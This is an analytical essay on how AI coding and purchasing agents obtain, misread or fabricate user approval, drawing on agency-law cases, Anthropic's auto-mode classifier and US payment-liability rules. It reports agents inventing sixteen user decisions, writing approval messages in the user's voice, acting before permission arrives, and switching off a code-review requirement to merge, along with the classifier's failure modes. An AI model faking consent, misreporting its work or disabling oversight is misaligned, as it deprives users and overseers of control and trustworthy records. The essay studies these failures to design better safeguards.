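An agent can keep a long job moving without treating the user's silence as approval. In November, Anthropic added a setting under which Claude Code denies any action that would otherwise wait at a permission prompt, then continues with the rest of the work. The job may be unfinished when the user returns, but the agent won't have taken any action she hadn't allowed.

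An agent may also act without asking. In *Proceed Without Asking*, Milco describes finding an instruction in Claude Code stating that the user was not watching and could not answer questions. The model was to take reversible actions that followed from the request without asking, and to stop only for destructive actions or real changes of scope. Milco was at the keyboard, with manual approval as the default, and objected that being reversible doesn't make an action authorized. That seems right, since reversibility is a reason to read a vague instruction generously but can't replace an instruction. The rule covers only actions that follow from the request, which keeps it fairly close to ordinary implied authority. The false statement that the user can't answer is harder to justify, because whether an assistant should ask first depends partly on how easily the user can answer.

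### How auto mode reads consent

The third substitute replaces the user's answer with a model's. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's March 24 announcement of a mode "where Claude makes permission decisions on your behalf". According to Anthropic, some actions go ahead without any check of consent, including reading files, editing files inside the project, and anything covered by the user's narrower standing rules. A language model acting as a classifier reviews the rest before they run.

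The classifier sees the user's messages and the actions the agent has requested, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed these so the agent couldn't persuade the classifier that, for example, the user had implicitly agreed earlier. It is sensible not to treat the agent's explanations as evidence of authorization, and agency law similarly doesn't let a representative create his own authority by claiming to have it.

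The classifier then has to decide whether the user authorized the action, which requires more than a connection to her goal. Whatever the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorized until she says otherwise. Anthropic gives several examples:

- "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorize deleting a whole batch of branches, which are separate lines of work on a program.
- "Can we fix this?" is a question, not an instruction to fix it.
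- "Cancel my job" doesn't authorize canceling the job with the most similar name, which might belong to someone else.

For the actions it covers, this rule is stricter than the law, under which permission for incidental acts can be implied. For example, a human assistant asked to clean up some branches could reasonably delete a few that were plainly finished. The strictness makes sense for a check that can send the agent back to ask, because a wrong approval may destroy someone's work, while a wrong refusal usually leads to one more attempt.

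In March 2026, Anthropic reported tests on real actions from its own employees' sessions. The full system blocked about 40 of 10,000 ordinary actions (0.4%) and missed about nine of 52 actions in which the agent had overreached (17%). With so few cases of overreach, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. An employee had refused each of the 52 actions or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test didn't cover overreach that nobody noticed.

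The classifier works in two stages. A quick first stage, instructed to block when in doubt, missed only 6.6% of the overreaching actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. A second stage then reasons step by step about whatever the first flagged. It cleared nearly all the false alarms, but its reasoning also led it to approve some actions that the first stage had rightly blocked.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but treated real signs of user approval as covering a different action. In one example, the user had said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed change to a shared program, and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the program's recorded history. In another, the user had approved a similar action once before. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

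Amazon's one-hour password involved the same error. The parent did type the password, and the user did ask for a cleanup, but each was consenting to something else. This mistake is harder to notice than an approval with no basis, because anyone who checks the record will find the user's own words.

The March figures describe an early version of the classifier. Anthropic has since moved it to a newer model, added rules about sensitive data and made other changes. The company hasn't reported a new miss rate on real overreaching actions, so it's unclear how much less often consent is now stretched to cover them.

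### What accepting the default authorizes

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Users who had never chosen a mode received a notice and started in auto mode automatically. Those who had chosen a different default might see a one-time prompt to switch. On team plans, an administrator's choice took priority, so an employee might work in a mode that only her employer had chosen.

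If a user reads a clear notice and keeps working, it's fair to infer that she accepts not being asked about every action. If she never noticed it, she is more like someone who ignores an offer in the mail. Either way, the more important question is what she would be accepting.

Suppose Ana tells a human assistant, "Don't ask me about each purchase. My accountant will look at them first." The assistant still has to keep to her $400 limit. If the accountant lets through a $460 ticket, his approval counts as hers only if she gave him the power to approve exceptions. If she only asked him to catch mistakes, he has missed one, and the purchase remains unauthorized.

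Anthropic has described auto mode in two ways. The March announcement refers to permission decisions made "on your behalf", which suggests that the classifier can approve exceptions for the user. An October update describes an automated check that lets safe actions go ahead and blocks risky ones, which suggests that the classifier is there to catch mistakes. The second reading is more plausible for most users. Someone who accepts a safety check is unlikely to think she is letting it expand her instructions, and the classifier's rules require it to look for her authorization, not to supply it.

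The case for making auto mode the default is that it protects users better than manual approval does. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers themselves refused 13.6%. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused only 6 that it would have allowed. Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because a model graded the sessions and people who choose auto mode may do different work, but both results favor auto mode.

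A defender of auto mode can argue further that if people approve almost everything without understanding it, their clicks didn't provide much authorization either, so replacing them with a competent check loses little authorization and prevents real damage.

This is a strong argument for using auto mode, but an action isn't authorized just because the classifier allows it. The classifier can allow an action because it is harmless, whether or not anyone wanted it. For example, an agent that adds an unrequested feature is only editing files inside the project, so nothing checks whether the user consented. The classifier can also block actions the user did authorize. Anthropic has made it block some actions, such as sending private code or passwords to an outside service, even when the user asks for them. That may be good protection, but it means the log of allowed and blocked actions isn't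 a reliable record of what the user wanted.

By clicking to approve an action, a user can also grant permission she hadn't given before. If she sees a $460 ticket, she can decide that she wants it after all, and her yes authorizes the agent to buy it. A classifier can only estimate what she has already decided. When her messages don't show what she decided, the classifier has no basis for an estimate, and the software has to ask her or leave the action undone. Auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, but a wrong approval doesn't trigger this.

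If Ana's agent buys the $460 ticket in such a mode, the provider can fairly reply that she agreed not to be asked. It can also cite the check as evidence that it took care, which may matter when a court decides who bears the loss. But it can't treat the classifier's approval as a new instruction from Ana, whose only instruction was to buy a refundable ticket for no more than $400.

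## When an agent supplies its own approval

In the last version of the Lisbon purchase, the agent never asked Ana to approve the non-refundable $460 ticket. It falsely recorded her approval in its log, then bought the ticket based on that entry. This is self-approval, a failure in which the permission an agent relies on comes from the agent instead of the user.

A human representative can't gain legal authority by claiming to have it. If he could, anyone could sell a stranger's house by saying that the stranger had agreed. Under section 2.03 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, apparent authority requires a third party's belief that is traceable to the principal, so a representative can't obtain or prove it by his own acts (New York State Bar Association, 2020). He can't create actual authority this way either, because his own belief that he has it must accord with what the principal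 communicated to him.

### A charter signed on the manager's own word

In *Armagas Ltd v Mundogas (The Ocean Frost)* (1986), the House of Lords applied this rule to a representative who claimed to have received permission. In 1980 two Danish shipowners wanted to buy a gas carrier from Mundogas, but only if Mundogas would rent it back for three years. Harald Magelssen, the company's chartering manager, had authority to agree to a sale but not to a three-year charter, and the buyers knew he had no general authority for such charters. A shipbroker told them that Magelssen had obtained specific approval for this one. In fact the broker had offered Magelssen a share in the ship, and the two were working together to deceive the buyers.

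Magelssen signed the charter at a minimum of $350,000 a month, or $12.6 million over three years. Mundogas thought it was renting the ship for only twelve months. After freight rates fell, it returned the ship in April 1982, and the buyers' company, Armagas, sued.

The trial judge reasoned that Magelssen couldn't agree to the charter, but that his position gave him apparent authority to tell outsiders that his company had approved it. The Court of Appeal found it extraordinary that, on this reasoning, a representative could bind the company by saying "I went back and asked, and they agreed" but not by saying "I have authority."

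The House of Lords agreed with the Court of Appeal. Lord Keith wrote that "no representation by Mr. Magelssen can help Armagas," because Armagas needed one from the responsible management of Mundogas. He added that the difficulty of checking with Mundogas in the time available was irrelevant.

Armagas also tried to hold Mundogas liable for the deceit of its employee, Magelssen, and lost for much the same reason. Armagas had relied on Magelssen himself, not on anything Mundogas had said or done. An employer can be liable for an employee's deceit when it has given the employee apparent authority. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court of Appeal finds PSP liable for deceitful representations made by agent* describes a 2025 English decision against a payment company on that basis.

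### When reporting an approval is enough

Seven years after *Armagas*, the English Court of Appeal reached an apparently opposite result in *First Energy (UK) Ltd v Hungarian International Bank Ltd*. The bank's regional manager, who was negotiating a credit agreement with First Energy, told the company that only head office could approve it. He later sent a letter offering the finance, and First Energy accepted. He had no authority to make the offer, but the court held the bank to the contract.

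Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *First Energy (U.K.) Ltd. v. Hungarian International Bank Ltd* explains that the trial judge distinguished the power to make the offer from the power to communicate the bank's approval of it. The manager had apparent authority only to communicate approval, but that was enough to bind the bank. According to Magrath (1993), in *An agent's apparent authority*, Lord Justice Steyn thought that a contrary ruling would defeat the parties' reasonable expectations and ignore how banks and their customers negotiate loans.

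Some lawyers doubted that both decisions could be right, but the Privy Council has since affirmed *First Energy* (Lee, 2014, *The Apparent Authority of the Unauthorised Agent*). Its decision in *Kelly v Fraser* (2012) concerned a Jamaican insurance executive, Michael Fraser, who moved about J$14.7 million into his new employer's pension plan. The transfer needed the trustees' approval, but they never heard about it. Clive Masters, who ran the department that administered the plan, nevertheless wrote to Fraser that the plan had received and invested the money. When the plan closed with a surplus, the trustees ignored the transferred money in calculating Fraser's share, which reduced it from about J$6.8 million to J$0.87 million.

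The court held that Masters had authority to confirm the transfer, but not to approve it. The trustees had left communication with members to his department, so they had presented him as the person who would report their decisions. Similarly, a company secretary can't decide for the board of directors, but outsiders can usually rely on her account of what it decided.

The two English cases are consistent because a report of approval binds the principal only if the principal chose that person to deliver such reports. Magelssen had passed on his company's approval of two earlier charters, but the buyers didn't know that and so couldn't have relied on it.

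The closest human parallel to the false entry in Ana's log comes from *Skandinaviska Enskilda Banken AB (Publ), Singapore Branch v Asia Pacific Breweries* (2011), decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal. Chia Teck Leng, the brewery's finance manager, cheated four foreign banks of about S$117 million. When the banks that later sued asked for proof that the brewery's board had accepted the loans, Chia gave them forged board resolutions, once just a day after the request.

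The banks relied on *First Energy* to argue that a company's most senior finance officer has authority to vouch for its board's resolutions. The trial judge rejected this because Chia's job title alone wasn't a statement by the brewery that he could vouch for the resolutions, and because the banks had taken the risk of forgery by not verifying the directors' signatures. White & Case's *A higher standard of financial prudence and responsibility for banks* (2011) reports that the banks lost their appeal largely because they hadn't followed their own checking procedures.

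An agent can wrongly treat an action as approved by the user in at least four ways: it can invent an approval, mistake its own words for the user's, act before the user answers, or mistake another agent's instruction for the user's. The law would treat these cases differently, and no legal category was made for them.

### Invented approval

In one recorded coding session, the user had started a planning process that was supposed to interview them and save their answers in a file that other agents would later treat as settled. The agent asked sixteen questions through a broken tool. Each time, the tool reported that the user had answered but returned no answer.

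The agent didn't mention that its questions were going unanswered. After each empty reply, it reasoned that the user had made a specific choice, such as merging changes automatically when possible. It saved sixteen such choices to a file as the user's decisions and presented a summary. The user, who had seen no questions, asked where the answers had come from. The agent admitted that it had made up all the decisions and withdrew the file.

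The nearest legal category is forgery, since the file attributed to the user choices that the user had neither made nor authorized. But a forger normally knows that the signature is false, and it isn't clear that the agent knew the choices weren't the user's. The tool's message gave it some reason to think the user had replied, but no reason to think they had chosen any particular option.

The law of forgery also assumes that the culprit can pay, which an agent can't do. Forgers are usually outsiders or disloyal employees, but this record came from software the user was running, and UETA's drafters would treat that software's acts as the user's own.

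### Misattributed approval

In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer (2026) describes asking the agent to find the five worst typos in a draft article. The agent found five, then produced a message in the user's voice: "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It then published the draft with the typos in it. When Dwyer asked about this, the agent replied, "Ha, no that was your message!"

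In another session, the agent asked whether to continue a search for cheap flights, then answered as if it were Dwyer, saying that this was enough and that Dwyer would check the remaining routes manually. Neither error did lasting harm, but Dwyer was running the agent with permission prompts switched off, so nothing else would have stopped a worse one.

*Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) adds two cases from other users. In one, the agent told itself to tear down an H100, an expensive AI chip, and then attributed the instruction to the user. In the other, it asked "Shall I commit this progress?" and treated its own question as the user's approval.

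This is better described as an absence of authority than as a mistake. The law of mistake is mostly about people who misunderstand the terms or circumstances of a deal, but here the agent misidentified the speaker. Dwyer hadn't said anything about publishing the draft, so the agent had no ambiguous instruction to misread, unlike an agent that picks the wrong "next Friday" for a flight.

The comparison with a human assistant is also strained, because courts have often dealt with assistants who misheard their employers but hardly ever with assistants who mistook their own remarks for their employers' orders.

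### Premature action

A user of Antigravity, Google's coding editor, reported in the forum post *Agent EXECUTING TOOL CALLS within the same turn as permission requests* that the agent proposed a change, asked, "Shall I proceed?", and then edited the file in the same turn, while the user was still reading the proposal. The agent wrote in its visible reasoning that it was awaiting confirmation. The software ran the edit as soon as the model requested it, so the user had no chance to refuse.

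The agent later said it had bundled the explanation with the action. A model's account of its own errors isn't reliable evidence of their cause, but this one fits the order of events in the post.

The old categories apply fairly well here. If the original instruction didn't cover the edit, the agent acted without authority, and the fact that it asked is good evidence that it needed the user's answer first. A later "yes" from the user might ratify the edit, provided the user knows the agent has already made it.

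The record can still mislead readers if the user types "yes" a minute later, thinking that the edit is waiting for approval. Someone who reads a summary of the session will find a question, an edit and an approval, and will naturally assume that the approval came before the edit unless they check the timestamps.

### Inherited approval

On large tasks, a main agent often divides the work among other agents, called subagents. Anthropic explains that a subagent receives the main agent's instruction in place of the user's message, so anything the main agent requests looks fully authorized. If Ana's main agent told a subagent to buy the $460 ticket, the subagent would see a clear order and might not see her $400 limit.

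Anthropic describes this as a weakness it designed around, not as an incident. Its classifier checks the instruction when the main agent hands it to a subagent, because the software can still identify the instruction at that point as the agent's choice and not the user's. This check can block the handover. Before the subagent's results go back to the main agent, a second check reviews everything the subagent did, but it can only attach a warning.

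Under section 3.15 of the Restatement of Agency, a representative may appoint a subagent only if he has authority to do so, and he is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. Because he can't pass on a power he doesn't have, the purchase would lack authority even though the subagent had followed its instruction exactly.

These rules assume that agents are people, and a person in the subagent's position could usually find out who the client was and call her. A software subagent may have no way to reach the user. The subagent's error resembles an innocent mistake and the main agent's resembles overreach, but neither description explains why nothing between the two agents caught the problem.

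Two kinds of self-approval can also combine. The planning file with sixteen invented decisions was meant for other agents. If the user hadn't objected, each of those agents would have treated those decisions as the user's settled choices.

### How often agents approve themselves

Nobody has published a rate for any of the four kinds. The session with sixteen invented answers comes from a 2026 analysis of 8,600 real coding sessions, which found severe "overselling" in 1.8% of sessions in a public collection. The researchers mention fabricated human approval in summarizing that figure, but overselling covers any claim that makes the work look more complete or better tested than it is. An agent that says its tests passed when it never ran them can count as overselling, even if it had permission for everything it did.

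The 1.8% therefore doesn't measure how often agents invent consent. Its denominator also includes many sessions in which the agent never needed to ask for anything. The same analysis found severe evasion of review or monitoring in 1.9% of sessions, but almost half of those cases came from a single user, possibly because that user had written unusually explicit review rules. Agents can only break approval rules that exist, so a useful rate would count failures per required approval. The researchers also designed their method to avoid false alarms, so it may have missed some cases.

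The evidence on misattributed and premature approvals consists of individual reports. Dwyer saw the error a few times in one day and then not again for months. After the article circulated, people described similar problems with other models and interfaces, often when a conversation neared the maximum length the model can handle. These reports show that the failure isn't unique to one user, but they don't establish how common it is.

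### "The user has confirmed"

Suppose the airline receives Ana's booking request with a note that any ticket over $400 needs her approval. The agent then orders the $460 ticket and adds the message "the user has confirmed". May the airline rely on that message?

If the airline had never seen the limit, the message would make little difference, because the airline could argue attribution or apparent authority without it. The airline would also have had no particular reason to check with Ana. English banks are in a similar position. *Tacking fraud* (2026) explains that a bank has no general duty to investigate payments and must do so only when particular circumstances put it on inquiry.

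Once the airline has seen the limit, it is in much the same position as the buyers in *Armagas*. It knows that the agent can't agree to this purchase alone, and its only evidence that Ana agreed is the agent's word. It can't rely on that, even if the fare was about to expire and Ana was asleep. If the confirmation arrives half a second after the price changed, the airline should also doubt that a person read anything, just as the Singapore banks might have wondered how a board could approve a loan overnight.

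The same rule applies when an outsider inserts a false confirmation into the conversation. Hill Dickinson's *Court finds fraudster did not have apparent authority to contract* (2025) describes a buyer of aircraft engines who paid the price into a fraudster's account. The fraudster had no apparent authority to contract for the seller, because apparent authority requires a representation by the principal.

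The airline's best reply relies on *First Energy*, but it works only if Ana chose the agent to report her approvals. She might have done so by accepting a booking service's terms that let merchants treat the agent's confirmations as hers. In *Armagas*, Lord Keith allowed for a similar situation, in which the principal tells the other side that it can trust the representative not to go ahead without approval. If Ana had given the airline such an assurance, she would probably have to honor the purchase and try to recover the loss from her provider.

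Connecting the agent to Ana's account shouldn't be enough, because that is more like giving Magelssen or Chia a job title than telling outsiders to trust their reports. The commercial reason for *First Energy* is also weaker when the principal is an individual. A bank's customers normally deal with head office through its staff, but the airline can contact Ana directly because it already has her email address and phone number.

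The airline could make a more awkward argument, that if the agent is only a tool, as UETA's drafters thought, its messages are Ana's. "The user has confirmed" would then be a statement by the principal, which is what the House of Lords required. The rule against self-authorization depends on there being both a principal and a representative, and the tool theory leaves only the principal.

A court could accept this, but doing so would make Ana's restriction pointless. She told the airline that the software couldn't spend more than $400 without her consent. If the software's message counts as that consent, the software can remove the limit at any time. The better reading is that the message may be attributable to her because her software sent it, but its effect depends on the context, as section 9(b) of UETA allows. The context includes her warning not to rely on the software alone for approval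 above $400. It also includes the fact that the message is false, which attributing it to her doesn't change.

### A channel the agent can't write to

A record of approval is useful evidence only if it would probably not exist without the user's approval. If the agent can write the record, it may exist whether or not the user approved. The approval must therefore reach the system that decides whether to act, such as the harness, a bank or the airline's server, through a channel the agent cannot write to.

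The Singapore banks failed this test even though they demanded board approval. Chia delivered every resolution himself. One bank's officers compared the directors' signatures by eye with signatures in public filings, which a forger could also consult. They never communicated with the company secretary or any director. They sent regular account statements to the brewery, but these went to Chia's department, where he had told his staff to pass them to him. Calling the company secretary on an independently obtained number would probably have been a better check than another signed resolution.

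To prevent invented approvals, the harness should save the user's answers directly instead of letting the model report them. With sixteen empty replies, the file would then contain sixteen blanks, and the work that depended on them could not start. To prevent premature action, the harness has to block the requested edit until a reply arrives, as a properly built permission prompt does, because a message from the model that it is waiting doesn't block the edit.

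Misattribution is harder to fix because its cause is uncertain. Dwyer first blamed the harness for labeling the model's own messages as the user's, but others suspected the model after seeing similar behavior elsewhere. If the harness is the cause, correct labels will fix the problem. If the model misreads correctly labeled messages, better labels may not help, so a separate program has to decide whether the user agreed, using the harness's record of what the user typed.

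When an agent inherits an approval, it should receive the user's own words with the task, or a program should compare the instruction with those words before the handover. A signed message from the main agent isn't enough, because it would prove which agent sent the instruction but not that Ana wanted it.

Anthropic's classifier partly follows the test, because Anthropic hides the agent's explanations and tool results from it. In the company's evaluations, including them made the classifier worse at catching overreach. The classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions when it was shown only the actions the agent requested, but it then blocked things users had plainly asked for, because it didn't have access to their requests.

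Because of this restriction, if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the ID in a list or made it up. Anthropic accepted this limitation in exchange for better protection against text planted by outsiders.

The agent also must not be able to remove the approval requirement. In another recorded session, a project required one person to review and approve new code before it could enter the main version. The agent told the user that the automated checks had passed and that it was merging the code. It then used its access to switch off the review requirement, merged the code and switched the requirement back on. The new code went live automatically. The agent hadn't forged a review, and the settings looked normal afterwards. Anthropic's classifier has a default rule against an agent changing its own permission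 settings, but a rule enforced by a model can fail, so it's safer not to give the agent that access.

Ordinary approval buttons may fail the test too. An agent that operates Ana's browser can click "approve" itself, and the website will record the same click as if she had done it. A fingerprint check on her phone would pass the test, provided the agent can't control the phone and the airline supplies the price and refund terms shown on it. If the agent supplies the text, it can describe a $460 non-refundable ticket as a refundable one for $390, and Ana will approve the purchase with her own fingerprint without seeing its real terms.

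## Who pays for a purchase the user did not authorize

By the time Ana objects to the $460 ticket, the money has left her account or the charge is on her credit card bill. She will probably call her bank before she considers suing anyone. The bank will apply federal payment rules, which treat debit cards and credit cards differently.

### Debit cards and bank transfers

Regulation E, the rule that implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, covers debit card payments and other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. (Businesses have the separate rules on payment orders described earlier.) Section 1005.2(m), which BankersOnline's *Part 1005* reproduces, counts a transfer as unauthorized if it meets three conditions:

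- A person other than the consumer initiated it.
- That person had no "actual authority to initiate the transfer".
- The consumer received no benefit from it.

Section 1005.6 then limits what the consumer can lose. If Ana reports a stolen debit card within two business days of learning about the theft, she loses at most $50. If she reports it later, she loses up to $50 of what the thief spent in those two business days, plus any later spending that the bank shows a prompt report would have prevented. Her total loss cannot exceed $500.

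Suppose a thief takes Ana's card on Monday and spends $460 that day and $300 on Friday. If Ana notices on Monday and calls the bank at once, she loses $50. If she notices on Monday but waits until Saturday to call, she loses $50 + $300 = $350. She also has to report any unauthorized transfer within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing it. If she doesn't, there is no limit on her liability for later transfers that a timely report would have stopped. Carelessness doesn't raise any of these limits. According to the official comment, this holds even if a consumer writes her PIN on the card.

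These limits don't apply if Ana gave the spender access herself. The definition of an unauthorized transfer excludes transfers by someone the consumer "furnished" with an access device, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorized. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* lists debit cards and PINs as access devices, along with other means a consumer may use to initiate a transfer, which would include an online banking password.

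Under the bureau's official comment, a consumer who lets a relative or colleague use her card is "fully liable for the transfers" until she notifies the bank, even if that person spends more than she allowed (CFPB, 2016). If Ana lends her card to a cousin with permission to spend up to $400 and he buys the $460 ticket, she loses the full $460, whereas she would lose $50 if a thief bought it.

This is less harsh than it looks, because Ana chose the cousin and knew the limit, while the bank knew about neither. She can also end her exposure by calling the bank. Telling her cousin is enough to revoke his authority under agency law, but under Regulation E she still bears the loss from anything he spends until she tells the bank. A user who disconnects an AI agent from her account but doesn't tell the bank takes the same risk.

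Goodwin reads the rule as covering AI agents too.

### Did Ana give her card to a "person"?

The comment refers to a person, but Ana gave her card details to a program. Regulation E, as reprinted by Lexaris, defines a person as "a natural person or an organization", and software is neither. A consumer's lawyer could therefore argue that the exclusion doesn't apply and that the $50 limit does.

But the word "person" appears in the main definition as well as the exclusion. A transfer is unauthorized only if a *person* other than the consumer initiated it. If the agent isn't a person for the exclusion, it isn't one for the main definition either. Ana then has to find someone else who initiated the purchase, and there are three main candidates.

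1. **Ana.** If the agent is her tool, as UETA's drafters thought, she initiated the payment herself. It isn't unauthorized, and no limit applies.
2. **The provider.** A company is a person, so the provider could have initiated the payment through its software. But if Ana typed her card number into the provider's app, she furnished the card to the provider, and the exclusion applies after all.
3. **An outsider.** If somebody planted the text that redirected the agent, he is a person, and Ana never gave him anything.

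So the argument fails in an ordinary case of overreach, since Ana bears the full $460 whether she or the provider initiated the purchase. It has a better chance if she never gave the provider her card, for example because the agent works in her own browser and uses a card she saved with the airline. She could then say that the provider initiated the purchase without receiving an access device. Her bank would answer that letting software use a logged-in account is a way of furnishing access, or that software running in her browser on her instruction is her tool. It isn't obvious who would win, though either argument would be enough for the bank.

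The official comment treats a thief's transfers as unauthorized when he obtained the card by fraud or robbery. An outsider who plants text doesn't obtain the card, but gets the agent to use it for him. The regulation's wording doesn't settle whether he thereby "initiated" the transfer, which is much the same question as whether the redirected purchase was a forgery.

Ana would also have to show that she received no benefit. She would get nothing from a ticket that a thief bought in his own name, but this one is in her name, for a trip she wanted to take. If she flies, she has benefited. If she refuses the ticket at once, she can argue that an unwanted, non-refundable ticket is no benefit, and her bank can argue that she could still use it.

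### Credit cards

Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act, limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use of a credit card to $50. The Act requires a card issuer seeking more to prove that the use was authorized. Use is unauthorized only if the person using the card had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority". This definition is narrower than Regulation E's, which mentions only actual authority. But it does not automatically exclude use by someone to whom the consumer gave the card, so whether that use was unauthorized depends on whether the person had apparent authority.

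Courts have usually treated a card's use as authorized when the cardholder handed over the card willingly. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a man had lent his card to a business associate with permission to charge up to $500, and the associate charged about $5,300. An Alabama court held that this was misuse by someone authorized to use the card, so the $50 limit on liability for unauthorized use didn't apply. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company had let a pilot buy jet fuel with its card, except for charter flights, and he bought about $89,000 of fuel for charter flights. The fuel sellers couldn't see the restriction, and a federal appeals court held that the company had to pay.

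Ana's position is close to theirs. She gave the agent her card to buy a flight, it bought one, and her limit was private. The same court later held, in *Minskoff v. American Express* (1996), that a cardholder who fails to read statements can create apparent authority for later charges, even if the card was obtained without permission. A user who ignores a year of small overspending by her agent may make the next, larger purchase harder to dispute.

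The cardholders in these cases dealt with people, though, and Regulation Z also refers to use "by a person". This raises the same problem as under Regulation E, because if the agent is not a person, either Ana or the provider used the card.

If Ana paid by credit card, she has a second way to dispute the charge, even if it was authorized. According to Goodwin, a consumer can dispute a purchase of goods or services that she didn't accept or that the merchant didn't deliver as agreed. She must write to the issuer within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge, and she may withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates.

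This works well if the airline promised a refundable fare and supplied a non-refundable one, but less well if it supplied exactly what the agent ordered. In the second case, Ana would have to argue that she never accepted the ticket, and the airline would reply that her agent accepted it for her when it clicked "buy". State contract law decides what counts as acceptance, so the dispute again depends on attribution and authority. Goodwin expects some users to present ordinary regret as a failure of acceptance or delivery. That seems likely, and an issuer reviewing a complaint may be unable to tell the two apart.

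When a customer successfully disputes a purchase, the merchant usually bears the loss in practice. The card issuer credits the customer and recovers the money from the merchant through the card network, which is called a chargeback. A large merchant may be able to pass the loss to the agent's provider by contract, as Goodwin notes, but a small hotel probably can't.

### What the banks have done

Banks have been asking who pays for agents' mistakes since at least January 2026, when the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, published a white paper on payments by AI agents. That month, the law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) warned that banks might unwittingly take on the risk that agents get purchases wrong. Regulation E requires a bank to correct "errors", which include incorrect transfers as well as unauthorized ones.

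Several large banks at first restricted outside AI agents. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reported in October that these agents could see customers' accounts but couldn't move money on their own. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reported that Citi didn't let agents log in to customers' accounts, though some approved services could still read account data. Bank of America said its restriction would last while it worked out who is liable for payments that an AI authorizes.

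The threat to their profits gave these banks another reason to be wary. Albu reports that US lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products paying more interest. An agent that does this with the customer's permission does not threaten the customer.

In November Citi added a section on outside AI agents to its online user agreement. If a customer gives an agent her login or other access to her accounts, Citi (2026) will treat "any access and actions taken by the agent as authorized by You". The same applies to anyone who uses the login after it has been "further shared, leaked, or otherwise distributed". Citi accepts no duty to investigate, even if the agent's actions conflict with the customer's instructions. The agreement makes her responsible for misinterpretations, unintended actions and actions that "exceed the authority granted by you except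 as otherwise permitted under applicable law".

PNC and Citizens took similar positions the same week. PNC changed its terms and Citizens emailed its customers a warning, according to Inteligencia (2026), *AI Agent Liability*. According to the headline of Collins (2026), *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, customers are "on their own" if an agent makes a mistake or is hacked. Wells Fargo's terms, in force since November 24, treat an AI agent as the customer's representative and apply even to transactions the customer didn't want or intend, according to a Korean news report, 송 (2026), *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*.

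These terms probably change little when an agent exceeds its instructions, because the official comment already makes a consumer liable when someone she gave access to does more than she allowed. Citi's term mainly removes the argument over whether software counts as a person.

The leak clause is different. Suppose a criminal steals Ana's password from the agent's provider and empties her account. Under the regulation that is an unauthorized transfer, because the thief is a person who had no authority, Ana received no benefit, and she never furnished him with anything. Under the official comment to section 1005.6, a bank's agreement can't impose more liability for such a transfer than the regulation allows, and consumers can't waive their rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. Citi could argue that giving a password to an agent amounts to giving it to whoever takes it from the agent.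 But the exclusion covers a person whom *the consumer* furnished with access, and leaving a password somewhere unsafe looks more like carelessness, which doesn't raise the limits on a consumer's liability.

The agreement makes an exception for "applicable law" in its sentence about the agent's own errors and excesses, but not in its sentence about leaks. The law still overrides the sentence about leaks, but a customer who reads only the agreement could easily conclude that she has no claim and never make one.

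Citi's section is also narrower than the headlines suggest, because it covers only agents that use Citi Online or Citi Mobile. Ana's agent uses neither when it types her Citi card number into the airline's checkout page, so the ordinary card rules should govern. Citi's agreement has a separate clause that treats any login with the customer's credentials as authorized, "regardless of the identity of the individual" using them. The new section explicitly applies the same idea to agents.

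It doesn't cover AI tools that Citi itself offers through its website or app, so, as Inteligencia points out, the same task carries a different risk depending on whose software does it. Citi has a fair reason for this, since it can test its own tools but not everyone else's. The difference also gives customers a reason to choose Citi's tools.

No court or regulator seems to have tested these terms, according to 송, and no US agency had taken a public position on them by late November.

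In the EU and the UK, Ana would start in a better position. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive and the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it, and the bank's record that somebody used her card or password doesn't necessarily prove that she did. The bank must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day, though she may have to bear up to €50, or £35 in the UK, if somebody misused a lost or stolen card or password. Neither law has an exclusion like Regulation E's for a person to whom she gave access. But she can lose the whole amount if, intentionally or through gross negligence, she broke her duty to keep her credentials safe, and a bank would certainly argue that pasting a password into an agent meets that test. Both laws also let a payer recover some authorized payments initiated through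 the merchant, if she hadn't agreed to an exact amount and the payment was more than she could reasonably have expected. That could cover an agent's overspending, though a bank would reply that the agent agreed to an exact amount, $460.

### Should AI providers pay instead?

Unlike the banks, the New York enforcement attorney whose view PYMNTS reported would make AI providers pay when their software exceeds its instructions.

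In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) suggests a test that can support this, which is to put the loss on the party that can prevent it most cheaply. When an agent sees a $400 limit and spends $460, that party is surely the provider, which can add a few lines of code to compare the two numbers before a payment goes out. Neither Ana nor the airline can add that check. Wagman's precedent is the move to chip cards, when the card industry made whichever party hadn't adopted chips bear certain losses from counterfeit cards, giving businesses a strong reason to upgrade.

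In other cases, the test can put the loss on someone other than the provider. Ana could prevent an ambiguous instruction more easily than the provider could, and an airline could stop planted text in its own customer reviews. Wagman's list of parties who might bear the loss also includes a merchant whose own agent may have extracted worse terms and a platform that may have ranked the options badly. Always charging the provider would also give users little reason to state their limits, and it would not help someone who runs free software on her own computer, because there may be no provider with money to pay.

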